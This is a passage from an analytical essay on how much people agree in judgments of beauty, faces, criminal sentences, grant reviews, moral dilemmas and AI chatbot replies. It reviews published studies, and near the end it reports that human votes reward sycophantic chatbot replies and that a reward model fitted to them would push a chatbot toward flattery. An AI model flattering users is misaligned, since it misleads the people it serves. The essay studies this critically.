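Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, asked 757 people in the United States to rate the beauty of photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each person rated 225 of the 900 pictures. In a follow-up, 59 people rated 45 pictures twice. They concluded that personal taste explained 58% of the variance in ratings, about three times the 19% explained by shared taste, and that the remaining 23% was unrepeatable.

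The 19% and 58% are not comparable with the variance components behind the beholder index, because Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations before averaging them. The squared correlation between two people's ratings is the share of the variance in one person's ratings that the other person's ratings can predict. This understates what they have in common, because the other person's ratings contain their own quirks and noise. In the model behind the beholder index, the shared part of the variance (leaving out differences in how generous raters are) equals the unsquared correlation.

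The unsquared figures are quite different. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.40 on average, and one person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.88 (the square root of 0.77). So the shared part is about 40%, the individual part about 48% and the noise about 12%. That implies a beholder index of about 0.55, or about 0.45 if both correlations come from the smaller follow-up. Another of Brielmann and Pelli's results supports the correction. In the main study, the pictures' average ratings alone explained 36% of the variance, almost twice the supposed shared part.

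Taste in these photographs was therefore about half shared and half individual. The true individual part may be a little smaller, because the 59 people made both sets of ratings in the same short study and could have remembered some of their first answers.

Men and women largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.94 between their average ratings. The main exception was pictures of nude couples. Women rated 12 of the 14 more than a point higher than men did.

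### How the figures compare

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings of abstract images, faces and scenes by the same 1,547 Australian twins. Using one twin from each pair, it found that lasting differences between people made up 69% of the variance in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The study excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated at less than 0.5, which makes tastes look somewhat more stable than they would in the general population.

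Figures in the table are comparable only within a column, and the entry marked with an asterisk is not comparable with any other. A high beholder index means tastes are individual, while a high correlation means people agree.

| Domain | Study | Beholder index (bi₁) | Correlation with the average of the others | Individual part of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Vessel and colleagues | | 0.85 | |
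| Faces | Hönekopp | about 0.5 | | |
| Faces | Bignardi and colleagues | | | 44% |
| Men's faces | Leder and colleagues | 0.36 | | |
| Landscapes | Vessel and colleagues | | 0.60 | |
| Scenes | Bignardi and colleagues | | | 35% |
| Vases | *On the beauty of vases* | | 0.64 | |
| Everyday photographs | Brielmann and Pelli | about 0.5 (converted) | | 58%* |
| Speech to a child | Bruder and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.54 | |
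| Lullabies | Bruder and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.51 | |
| Opera singing | Bruder and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.49 | |
| Pop singing | Bruder and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.40 | |
| Speech to adults | Bruder and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.36 | |
| Interiors of buildings | Vessel and colleagues | | 0.40 | |
| Exteriors of buildings | Vessel and colleagues | | 0.38 | |
| Artworks | Vessel and colleagues | | 0.31 | |
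| Abstract artworks | Leder and colleagues | 0.74 | | |
| Abstract images | Bignardi and colleagues | | | 69% |

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because each team chose its own items. Three teams compared faces with art or abstract images, and all found that people agreed more about the faces. The teams differ on whether people agree more about faces or natural scenes.

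Humour may be one of the more individual domains, since jokes had the weakest shared preferences of the ten datasets that Higashi analysed. Guessing the figures for poetry, smell or instrumental music from those in the table would be risky, because Bruder and colleagues tried to predict agreement about voices from the results for images, and most of their predictions failed.

### Images with the same average but different disagreement

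Agreement also varies from item to item within a domain. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) asked people to submit pictures whose beauty others would either dispute or agree on. New participants rated the pictures from 1 to 7, and the researchers picked two sets of four pictures, all with average ratings between 3.5 and 4.

| Disputed images | Mean | Standard deviation | Undisputed images | Mean | Standard deviation |
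|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull terrier | 3.5 | 2.1 | Bookshop | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Tacos | 3.9 | 2.1 | Reeds | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Abstract art | 3.5 | 2.2 | Farm | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Coral reef | 3.6 | 2.0 | House | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically fall from the mean. Most ratings of the undisputed images were near the middle of the scale, while ratings of the disputed images clustered at both ends. A distribution with two peaks fitted the disputed images' ratings better than a distribution with one, except for the coral reef, where both fitted equally well.

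A consensus target built from average ratings would score the tacos and the bookshop almost the same, even though most people would find the bookshop middling, while the tacos would please some people and put others off. Personalization could therefore help a lot in deciding who sees the tacos, but very little with the bookshop.

The contrast is probably weaker than the table suggests. Pombo and colleagues chose the most extreme cases from more than 360 pictures, and some of those would have been extreme by chance. When a new group rated all eight images, the standard deviations were only about a fifth larger for the disputed set than for the other set, down from about half in the first round. The spread also includes noise and differences in how people use the scale. The new group rated the images twice, but the test-retest correlation of 0.93 is for each person's average over all the images.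 It shows that people who gave high ratings overall tended to do so again, but not whether they liked the same images both times.

Participants also had little idea how varied their own ratings were. They could estimate their average rating for a set of four (correlations with the true averages were 0.74 and 0.64), but their estimates of the spread were not significantly related to the real spread. So developers would probably learn more from collecting users' ratings than from asking users how varied their tastes are.

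Items differ so much that researchers can remove the difference between two domains by choosing items carefully. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, Isik and Vessel (2019) selected 15 dance videos and 15 landscape videos, matched on how much people's ratings varied in a pilot study.

### Why people agree more in some domains

Vessel's explanation is that some judgments have practical consequences. How people judge faces and landscapes is more likely to affect their daily decisions, so different people come to value similar features. Few people have to act on their opinion of a painting or a façade, so their tastes have no such reason to converge. If this is right, people should generally agree more about natural things than about human artefacts.

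The explanation fits the results it came from but fits other results poorly. Bruder and colleagues reasoned that lullabies, which occur all over the world, are the most natural kind of singing and opera the least, so they expected the most agreement about lullabies, less about pop and the least about opera. Instead, people agreed as much about opera as about lullabies, and least about pop. The researchers also expected equal agreement about the two kinds of speech, but it was clearly higher for speech to a child. Among Brielmann and Pelli's photographs, shared taste was weakest for animals and somewhat stronger for objects, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, although the differences were small. The results for vases and coral reefs do not fit it either.

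Another explanation is that people attach similar meanings to the same subject. Most people like a picture of a garden, which they associate with leisure, more than a picture of a car park, which they associate with work. Abstract paintings have no obvious subject, so viewers supply their own associations, which differ. This explanation fits earlier studies, cited by Leder and colleagues, in which people agreed more about representational paintings than abstract ones.

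However, people can have the same impression of a picture without liking it equally. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) asked 50 art history students and 50 psychology students to rate three abstract works on 14 scales. The students mostly agreed on whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad. They did not agree on the other 11 scales, including whether they liked it and whether it was interesting. Three works are too few for precise figures, but a second study gave similar results. Shared meaning may be necessary for agreement in some domains, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

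*Aesthetic experience models human learning* suggests instead that agreement depends on how many qualities there are to enjoy. A listener may enjoy a piece of music for its tempo, its harmony, the player's skill or the sadness it brings on. The more such qualities there are, the more ways people can weigh them. This could explain why people agree about the shapes of vases, which offer few qualities. It doesn't explain the lack of agreement about the computer-generated objects in the Princeton study, which also offered little besides their appearance.

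Learning can produce agreement as well as disagreement. In Bruder's study, listeners with more musical experience agreed more with the rest of the group about all three kinds of singing (correlations of 0.33 to 0.40), but not about speech. Half the listeners said they liked opera, and Bruder and colleagues suspect that these fans had learned a common idea of good operatic singing. The fans agreed slightly more than the other listeners, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Specker's study, art history students did not agree noticeably more than psychology students, so training does not always increase agreement.

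### What twins reveal about the origins of taste

Researchers can study twins to test how much of a person's taste comes from genes or from growing up in a particular family. Bignardi and colleagues correlated the ratings of the two people in each pair and averaged the results over abstract images, scenes and faces. The correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Having the same genes and childhood home made two people's tastes only slightly more alike.

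That leaves a large role for experiences that differ even between twins. Laura Germine, who led the team that first collected the ratings, came to the same view about faces. In Psychologie Aktuell's *Is beauty really in the eye of the beholder?*, she suggests that friends and the media a person sees may be among the important influences. Noise also makes twins' ratings differ, so experience doesn't explain all of the remaining difference.

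The twin study also measured taste-typicality, or how closely a person's ratings match the average of everyone else's. Genetic differences explained 36% of the variation in typicality for scenes and 33% for faces. They explained none of it for abstract images, where the twins' shared upbringing explained 29%.

These results don't necessarily support Vessel's explanation that people inherit a common taste in faces and landscapes but learn their taste in art. Heritability describes why people differ, and the question here is why they agree. If everyone had inherited the same taste in faces, typicality would not vary, and there would be nothing for genetic differences to explain. Typicality is also a poor measure of what a person likes, because two people can be equally far from the average and still disagree completely.

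How typical a person's taste is matters more for deciding whom a common standard suits. People with typical tastes in one kind of image tended to have typical tastes in others, although there was no clear link between abstract images and faces. *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that people with unusual taste in images also tend to have unusual taste in sounds. A company that matched all its images and voices to consensus taste would therefore tend to disappoint the same users repeatedly.

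### Predicting the appeal of films

*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser, 2026) tested how much of a shared taste comes from simple visual features. The researchers showed 37 people the nature documentary *Home* and 30 others *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of Van Gogh's paintings. Both films played without sound, and viewers moved a slider to rate the picture's appeal from moment to moment. The researchers computed 12 features of each frame, covering colour, symmetry, motion and "visual fluency", which is roughly how well the parts of an image combine into a whole.

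For both films, a model trained on the average ratings of all but one viewer could predict the remaining viewer's ratings, so viewers' tastes had something in common even for the painted film. The predictions were more accurate for *Home*, as we would expect whether agreement comes from practical consequences or shared meanings.

But the films also differ in variety. About 41% of *Loving Vincent* is largely monochrome, and its features vary in fewer independent ways, so viewers had less to agree about. Each person also rated a film only once. The weaker predictions for *Loving Vincent* could reflect noisier ratings as well as more individual tastes.

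Models trained on one film also predicted ratings of the other, mainly from colour. People tended to prefer colourful frames, and they tended to like green and blue more than red and yellow. Ekinci and colleagues suggest that people like green and blue because they associate them with water, sky and forests. If so, even agreement about colour may depend on shared meaning.

Frames with high visual fluency, meaning that their parts resembled each other and combined well, were more appealing in *Home* but less appealing in *Loving Vincent*. Viewers may look at paintings more reflectively and enjoy images that take some effort. The measure may also work badly for paintings, because the neural network behind it was trained on photographs. Either way, a model that learned a common standard from nature footage would get some things right about painted images, such as colour, and others backwards.

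## When is disagreement a difference of taste, and when is it error?

Students in Kramer and colleagues' study largely agreed on how masculine or feminine a stranger's face looked, but kept disagreeing about how dominant it looked. We can't tell from their ratings whether a student who twice rates a mild-looking man as dominant has an unusual taste or has made the same mistake twice.

Across the full set of judgments, agreement is a poor guide to whether a question has a right answer. The percentages below are 1 minus the beholder index (bi₁), so a higher percentage means more agreement.

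| Judgment of a stranger's face | Shared part of lasting differences | What could prove a rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 82% | A date of birth |
| Masculine or feminine | 79% | The person's sex, in part |
| Attractiveness | 69% | Nothing obvious |
| Trustworthiness | 59% | The person's behaviour |
| Dominance | 45% | The person's behaviour |
| Resemblance to the rater's own parent | 18% | A photograph of the parent |

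The students agreed more about attractiveness, the standard example of a matter of taste, than about trustworthiness, which a person's conduct could confirm or refute. Each question had only ten raters, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain, and trustworthiness and dominance swapped ranks for celebrities' faces.

The disagreement in the last row reflects neither a difference in taste nor an error, because the students were comparing the faces with different parents and could all have been right. Many chatbot requests also have correct answers that differ between users, even users with the same tastes. For example, whether a running plan is safe depends on the runner's knees. Personalization makes such answers more accurate.

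People can also agree because they all follow the same misleading cue. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces. Among judgments of character, those of friendliness depended most on the face and those of creativity least. They suspect that people judge friendliness from features that resemble a happy expression. A person whose mouth naturally turns up would then look friendly to nearly everyone, whatever their character.

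### Private taste in a gallery, disparity in a courtroom

In 1979, interviewers asked US federal judges to sentence the offenders in 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 judges. The facts explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and the judges' general harshness or leniency explained 21%. Another 23% came from judges giving different weight to the same fact, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud.

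Those figures imply a beholder index of about 0.34 (23 divided by 23 + 45), close to the 0.36 for men's faces in Vienna. The estimate is rough because the judges sentenced each case only once and some of the 23% must be noise. Researchers call such differences "private taste" when people rate faces but "disparity" when judges sentence offenders.

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides the disagreement between judges into three parts. Level noise is the difference in average severity between judges (the rater effect). Pattern noise is the difference in how judges rank the cases (the individual component). Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day. Only occasion noise is noise in the narrower sense of a rating that doesn't recur.

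They write that pattern noise is often the largest of the three and that it reflects people's "values, preferences, and tastes", but they object to a defendant's sentence depending on which judge happens to take the case. This argument about equal treatment holds even if nobody knows the correct sentence. It has less force in a gallery, where visitors choose pictures for themselves rather than imposing a decision on someone else, as a judge does.

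Some of the judges' disagreement was clearly about values. Clancy and colleagues asked them to name the main goal of their sentences in four of the cases. For an older bank robber with a long record, 47% mainly wanted to keep him from committing more crimes, 30% to deter other people, and 13% to give him the punishment he deserved. In 12 of the 16 cases, no goal had a majority. (The article's text says 13, but its table shows a majority for rehabilitation in one of those.) Clancy and colleagues conclude that sentencing guidelines would replace the order each judge creates with one created by a commission. Guidelines are a consensus target and can make sentences more equal even if the commission has chosen the wrong goals.

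According to the University of Cambridge, a doctoral researcher named Uhl doubts that busy judges pay much attention to the hypothetical cases used in this kind of study. If they don't, careless answers could look like real inconsistency. But carelessness should mostly produce occasion noise, and would not easily explain why some judges treated fraud as more serious than other judges did across many cases. Clancy and colleagues also asked judges separately how much each fact should matter, and their answers closely matched the sentences they gave, with some correlations above 0.9.

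### Grant applications and exam essays

Research on grants and exams treats lasting differences between raters as error from the start. One common measure of reliability is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from the items themselves:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \big(\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\big)/k}$$

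Here k is the number of raters whose scores are averaged. The rater-by-item variance, which counts as taste in the beholder index, only lowers reliability in this formula.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, applied the measure to 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (2012) found 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. The same formula gives about 0.16 for the Vienna ratings of abstract paintings and 0.45 for those of men's faces. Reviewers therefore agreed about grant applications only slightly more than students did about abstract art.

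Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. If the disagreement is error, averaging that many reviews works well because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Averaging 16 viewers' ratings of the paintings would be just as reliable, but the viewers would still differ in taste.

Like the beholder index, reliability depends on how much the items differ. The funder with the lowest reliability had reviewers whose scores differed least, but its applications also received a narrow range of scores. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, give a related warning about a study that found no agreement among reviewers of top-quality proposals.

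Differences in how strict reviewers are explain very little of the disagreement in Norway. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's general severity, the disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. The rest could be pattern noise or occasion noise, which can't be separated here because the reviewers did not score the same application twice.

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), Carole Lee objects to treating all disagreement between peer reviewers as a failure. Reviewers can reasonably differ over how to interpret and apply a criterion. For example, two reviewers may both value originality, but one looks for a new method and the other for a new question. Lee argues that low reliability alone can't distinguish such differences from arbitrary ones.

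Reviewers also disagree where one would expect firmer answers. In *Structured peer review* (2024), a pilot at 23 journals, they agreed most often about a manuscript's flow and structure (72%) and least often about whether its statistics were appropriate and well described (52%). These percentages are hard to compare, since some agreement occurs by chance and the question about statistics covered several things at once. But the lower figure doesn't make statistical methods a matter of taste, because they can be plainly wrong.

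Exam graders agree with each other much more than grant reviewers do. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two trained graders and seven AI models mark two stories and two email replies by each of 30 students of Chinese. With two raters, the reliability of a student's average score across the four tasks was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for the models. This gap is imprecise because the study had so few graders and students. It may also no longer exist, since newer models have replaced all those tested, which ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

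The models did not differ much in which students they generally favoured. They disagreed mostly about particular essays. For example, one model might favour a student's first story but not the second. These differences count as error in the 0.71, whether they were lasting preferences or noise.

Both the graders and the models followed detailed official guidelines, which probably produced much of their agreement. For example, a story based on four pictures had to cover all four to get a top score. Two graders who apply this rule correctly will agree even if both prefer a livelier story that skips a picture. High reliability in an exam therefore shows that the graders applied the standard the same way, but not that the standard rewards the best writing.

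### Hume, Kant and faultless disagreement

Statistics can show that a difference between two people is lasting, but philosophers disagree about whether one of them must then be wrong. The philosopher David Hume took a middle position in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that beauty depends on people's feelings, but thought it absurd to call the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

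Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. So a small minority can be right. On Hume's view, a representative panel could easily be wrong about art because few of its members would be qualified.

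But Hume also allowed that good critics can differ without anyone being at fault, because of their temperament or the customs of their time and country. He suggested that a reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and perhaps Tacitus at 50. In modern terms, he would count some of the individual component as error and some as taste, depending on who the raters are.

A common objection is that Hume's account is circular if we can recognize good critics only by their liking for good art. Some of his criteria avoid this, because we can check how much practice a critic has had without asking what they like. A harder problem is that the key proves only what was in the wine, not that a hint of iron makes wine worse.

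Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) distinguished more sharply between the agreeable and the beautiful. A man who enjoys Canary wine should say that it is agreeable to him, and he has no quarrel with people who dislike it. But if he calls a building beautiful, he demands that everyone agree, though he doesn't predict that they will. Kant thought this demand was legitimate because the pleasure of beauty comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, two faculties that all people have, rather than from appetite or personal interest.

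Kant also held that no rule can prove that something is beautiful, and that people have to judge for themselves. A reader who takes no pleasure in a poem is not obliged to call it beautiful, even if a hundred others praise it. An average rating therefore could not settle whether something is beautiful, however large the panel. Kant's distinction is hard to apply to ratings because a 6 out of 7 looks the same whether it comes from disinterested pleasure or from a fondness for seaside holidays.

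More recent philosophers ask whether two people can disagree without either being mistaken. Max Kölbel's paper *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines this as a case where one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither is at fault. Suppose Anna believes that a painting is beautiful and Ben believes that it isn't. There is a simple argument that one of them must be wrong. If the painting is beautiful, Ben is mistaken, and if it isn't, Anna is.

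Suppose Anna says a painting is beautiful and Ben says it isn't. If "beautiful" means "beautiful to me", neither is mistaken, but they don't actually disagree, since Anna can accept that the painting isn't beautiful to Ben. Relativists, including Kölbel, say that the same claim can be true by Anna's standard and false by Ben's. This keeps the disagreement, though critics ask what the two could gain by arguing. Realists say that one of them is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. But realism would not by itself justify a common standard for images, because Anna may have poor taste and still have good reason to want pictures she likes.

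### What ordinary people think about right answers

Hume and Kant assumed that people ordinarily treat some judgments of beauty as better than others. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, tested this assumption with more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Participants considered a disagreement with someone over whether something they found beautiful really was beautiful. Most did not choose the answer that one side was right, although the proportions varied between countries.

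People are more willing to see right answers in moral disputes than in disputes about taste. In *The Psychology of Meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) compared statements about science, morality, social conventions and taste. Participants treated core moral beliefs as almost as objective as scientific ones, and clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. In experiments published in 2012, Goodwin and Darley found that people see a moral belief as more objective when they think more people share it.

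Later results point the other way. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2020) redesigned the questions to address doubts that earlier studies had measured beliefs about objectivity. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. The answers seem to depend heavily on how researchers explain the question, so the evidence about morality is less settled than the evidence about beauty. These surveys can help predict whether users would object to personalized moral advice, but they can't settle whether moral claims are objectively true.

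### Agreement about moral questions

Several studies suggest that people have lasting moral differences, though none gives a beholder index. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) used dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. Over short periods, a person's overall pattern of answers was quite stable. Single ratings sometimes changed, and the changes seemed to come from most participants, not just a few inconsistent ones. A series of answers is therefore more informative about someone's moral views than a single answer, which is noisy.

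People also seem to apply different principles. Clearer Thinking predicted participants' moral judgments from 15 features of each scenario. About eight features were enough to predict most people's judgments, but which eight varied from person to person. For most scenarios, the answers ranged from perfectly acceptable to maximally immoral, but one unusual answer at each end could produce that range, so it doesn't show that extreme disagreement was common.

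*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020) shows more clearly how principles differ. Participants judged a man's act that would cause harm only if enough other people did the same, and the study varied how many others wanted to. Participants judged in three ways that an average would hide: 55% always found the act acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answer depending on how many others wanted to do it.

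Differences between cultures can be smaller than one might expect. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* had people in Tehran rate 150 everyday situations. The ratings reflected whether someone had broken a norm, what they intended, and the social feelings involved, much as in an earlier American study. But only 25 people took part, and two groups can consider the same things and still reach different verdicts.

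Even complete agreement would not prove that a moral judgment is right. Large majorities in many past societies accepted slavery, so it would have been acceptable under a consensus target built from their ratings. Disagreement also does not prove that a moral question has no answer. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because one believes it deters murder and the other believes it doesn't, so at least one of them is wrong about the facts.

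Some moral variation is error by people's own standards. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the evidence, describes studies in which judgments shifted with the order of the scenarios or with feelings of disgust. Most people would say that the order in which they read two stories doesn't affect which act was worse. If the order changes their answer, they have made a mistake, whether or not morality is objective. But checking for such shifts can reveal only inconsistency, so it won't catch someone who applies a bad principle every time.

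### Three tests for error

The most convincing test is evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. A date of birth can show that nine out of ten people misjudged someone's age. The lack of such evidence today doesn't make a question one of taste, since the wine tasters' remarks looked like personal quirks until the barrel was empty. Evidence may also settle only part of a question. Reoffending rates could show that a judge is wrong about whether longer sentences deter crime, but not whether deterrence matters more than giving offenders what they deserve. Similarly, when a chatbot gives advice about a loan, the total interest is a matter of arithmetic, but whether to pay less overall or have more money each month depends on the borrower.

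Where no such check exists, researchers can see whether people agree more as they gain expertise. Hume's account suggests that they should, since practice removes mistakes. Hesselberg and colleagues expected this too, but reviewers chosen by funders for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others. These reviewers may have noticed more problems over which informed people can differ, or they may have received the hardest applications. When experts do agree, they may simply have learned the same conventions from the same training, as Bruder and colleagues suspected of opera fans. Their agreement is better evidence of a right answer if they trained separately and can be identified as experts by something other than their verdicts.

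Discussion can also lead people to agree, either because they hear good reasons or because they give in. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave students a logic puzzle with a provably correct answer. Only 9% solved it alone, but 75% of small groups did, mostly by working through the arguments together. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that members of review panels may agree because they defer to authority or to the first opinion they hear. A panel's single score also hides how far its members disagreed beforehand.

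Researchers can tell whether agreement comes from reasons or from deference by having several groups consider the same items separately. If it comes from reasons, the groups should tend towards the same answer, while deference should lead them to different ones. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something similar with songs in 2006, though their participants did not discuss their choices. More than 14,000 people chose music by unknown bands. Many of them were placed in one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could be a hit in one world and a failure in another.

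## How much do people agree about text written by AI?

People mostly agree on whether an AI answer is correct, but much less on which of two decent answers is better. It is unclear how much of this disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste, because researchers have rarely asked the same person to judge the same AI text twice.

### A large study in which nobody judged the same replies

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers votes by 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States up to June 2026. Each participant talked to two anonymous models about whatever they liked, then chose an overall winner. They also compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust. Excluding ties, they cast 50,769 votes on 51 models.

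The researchers tried to predict each winner from features of the conversations, such as length, flattery and whether the model achieved the user's goal. They were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and nothing else they tried did much better. Having an AI model read both conversations, even with the rater's past reasoning, changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. Allowing for hidden groups of raters with different preferences didn't help either.

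Prolific's data can't support its conclusion that people who pick a winner mostly agree on which response was stronger. Every participant had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same pair of replies. Nobody judged a pair twice either, so there is no way to separate taste from noise.

The 66% isn't evidence of much agreement anyway. If it were the best accuracy possible without knowing the rater, two people judging the same pair would agree between 55% and 66% of the time. The low figure applies if every pair splits people 66 to 34 (0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55), and the high one if people are unanimous about 32% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. People may agree more than this if the predictors missed things that most raters notice, such as a factual error, but then the 66% would mainly reflect the predictors' weakness.

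Knowing the rater may have helped so little because there was little data per rater. The average participant cast about two decisive votes, and only 2,386 people made five or more comparisons.

Prolific also found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's five answers about each comparison. The similarity to the 66% is probably a coincidence, since one is a share of variance and the other is a share of correct guesses, although Prolific thinks it probably isn't. The factor shows that someone who prefers a model overall also tends to rate its style and trustworthiness higher, but not that anyone else would prefer the same model.

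Prolific sells human data, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that developers should study people in more depth. That is a reason to check its interpretation of the votes, though not to distrust the votes themselves. Prolific accepts that the unpredictable 34% could be noise or a signal it can't yet interpret, and it plans a repeat study to find out which.

### Styles of judging and the weakness of demographics

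HUMAINE has better evidence on how people choose between models. In about 42% of votes, the winning model was rated higher on all or nearly all qualities. In 41%, it won on some qualities and tied on the others. In the remaining 17%, people chose a model they had rated worse on at least one quality, for example because it was friendlier, even though it accomplished less.

Prolific divided these styles into finer patterns and found that people repeated a pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even across different topics and sessions. Some of this repetition could be habit rather than judgment, since a person who always clicks the same side to finish quickly would also have a stable style.

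People also differ in how readily they call a tie. A predictor distinguishing decisive votes from ties ranked them correctly 56% of the time without the person's history and 65–70% with it.

Age, country, education and ethnicity had almost no connection with judging style (about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). That figure is more relevant than Prolific's headline claim that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, which is based only on how much people write in their optional comments.

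A study with a better design also found that demographics predict little. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated how harmful the same 150 chatbot prompts were, from 0 to 100. Demographics and psychological measures, such as moral values and empathy, explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

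People can differ in predictable ways even when their demographics reveal little. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts from ratings of the other 100. Its predictions were off by 25 points on average when it saw the group's average ratings, and by 20 when it saw the person's own. Part of the improvement probably came from learning how high or low each person tends to score, rather than which prompts they consider worse. The ratings were also of users' prompts, so they don't directly show how people would judge a chatbot's replies.

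Small demographic differences can matter when added up over thousands of people. In HUMAINE, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and GPT chat models did better in the UK. Many models score so close together that a small difference in how each country votes can move them several places. A developer could use these rankings to choose a default model for the UK, but they would barely help predict what one UK user wants.

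### Agreeing to reward flattery

People can agree for a bad reason, as when they judge a stranger friendly because of the shape of his mouth. HUMAINE suggests that flattery affects votes for AI text in a similar way. Prolific used an AI model to score how sycophantic each side of a comparison was, then calculated how the odds of winning changed when one side was more sycophantic by one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

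Across all votes, the odds ratio was 1.33, which would raise an even chance of winning to 57%. Adjusting for each model's overall strength lowered the ratio to 1.12, or about a 53% chance. Achieving the user's goal mattered more, with an adjusted ratio of 1.28, and longer answers had no advantage (0.96).

Prolific attributes the ratio's fall from 1.33 to 1.12 after adjusting for model popularity to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. This seems backwards, because if sycophantic models were generally weak, they would lose more often and lower the unadjusted ratio. The fall suggests that the more popular models were somewhat more sycophantic, although Prolific reports that models relying on flattery rank near the bottom. The 1.12 could also be too low, because if flattery makes a model more popular, adjusting for popularity removes part of flattery's effect.

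Even the smaller effect is a problem for training a chatbot on consensus, because a reward model fitted to these votes would push it towards the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies.

### What happens when people judge the same responses

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) avoided one of HUMAINE's problems by collecting 25 ratings for each of 750 AI responses and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of responses. The responses answered 50 open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. People often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

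They measure disagreement about a single response with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all 25 people give the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Entropy ignores how far apart the ratings are. A response that half the raters score 3 and half score 4 has the same entropy as one that half score 1 and half score 5, but only the split between 1 and 5 suggests a real conflict.

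Another result from Jiang and colleagues may explain some of the spread. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Raters who compare two answers this similar may have no real preference and choose almost at random.

Raters can seem to disagree more than they do when they aren't allowed to call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas generated by AI systems and had the option of a tie. Two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one chose a winner and the other called a tie. Forcing everyone to choose would have turned some of those ties into apparent conflicts. For this reason, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates the effects of forced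 choice from rater error.

### A breakdown of ratings for emojis

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight AI models express the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated all eight models' emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale. Sadab and Sakhawat then split the ratings into components.

| Source of variation | Share | What it covers |
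|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 29.1% | How generous each rater is |
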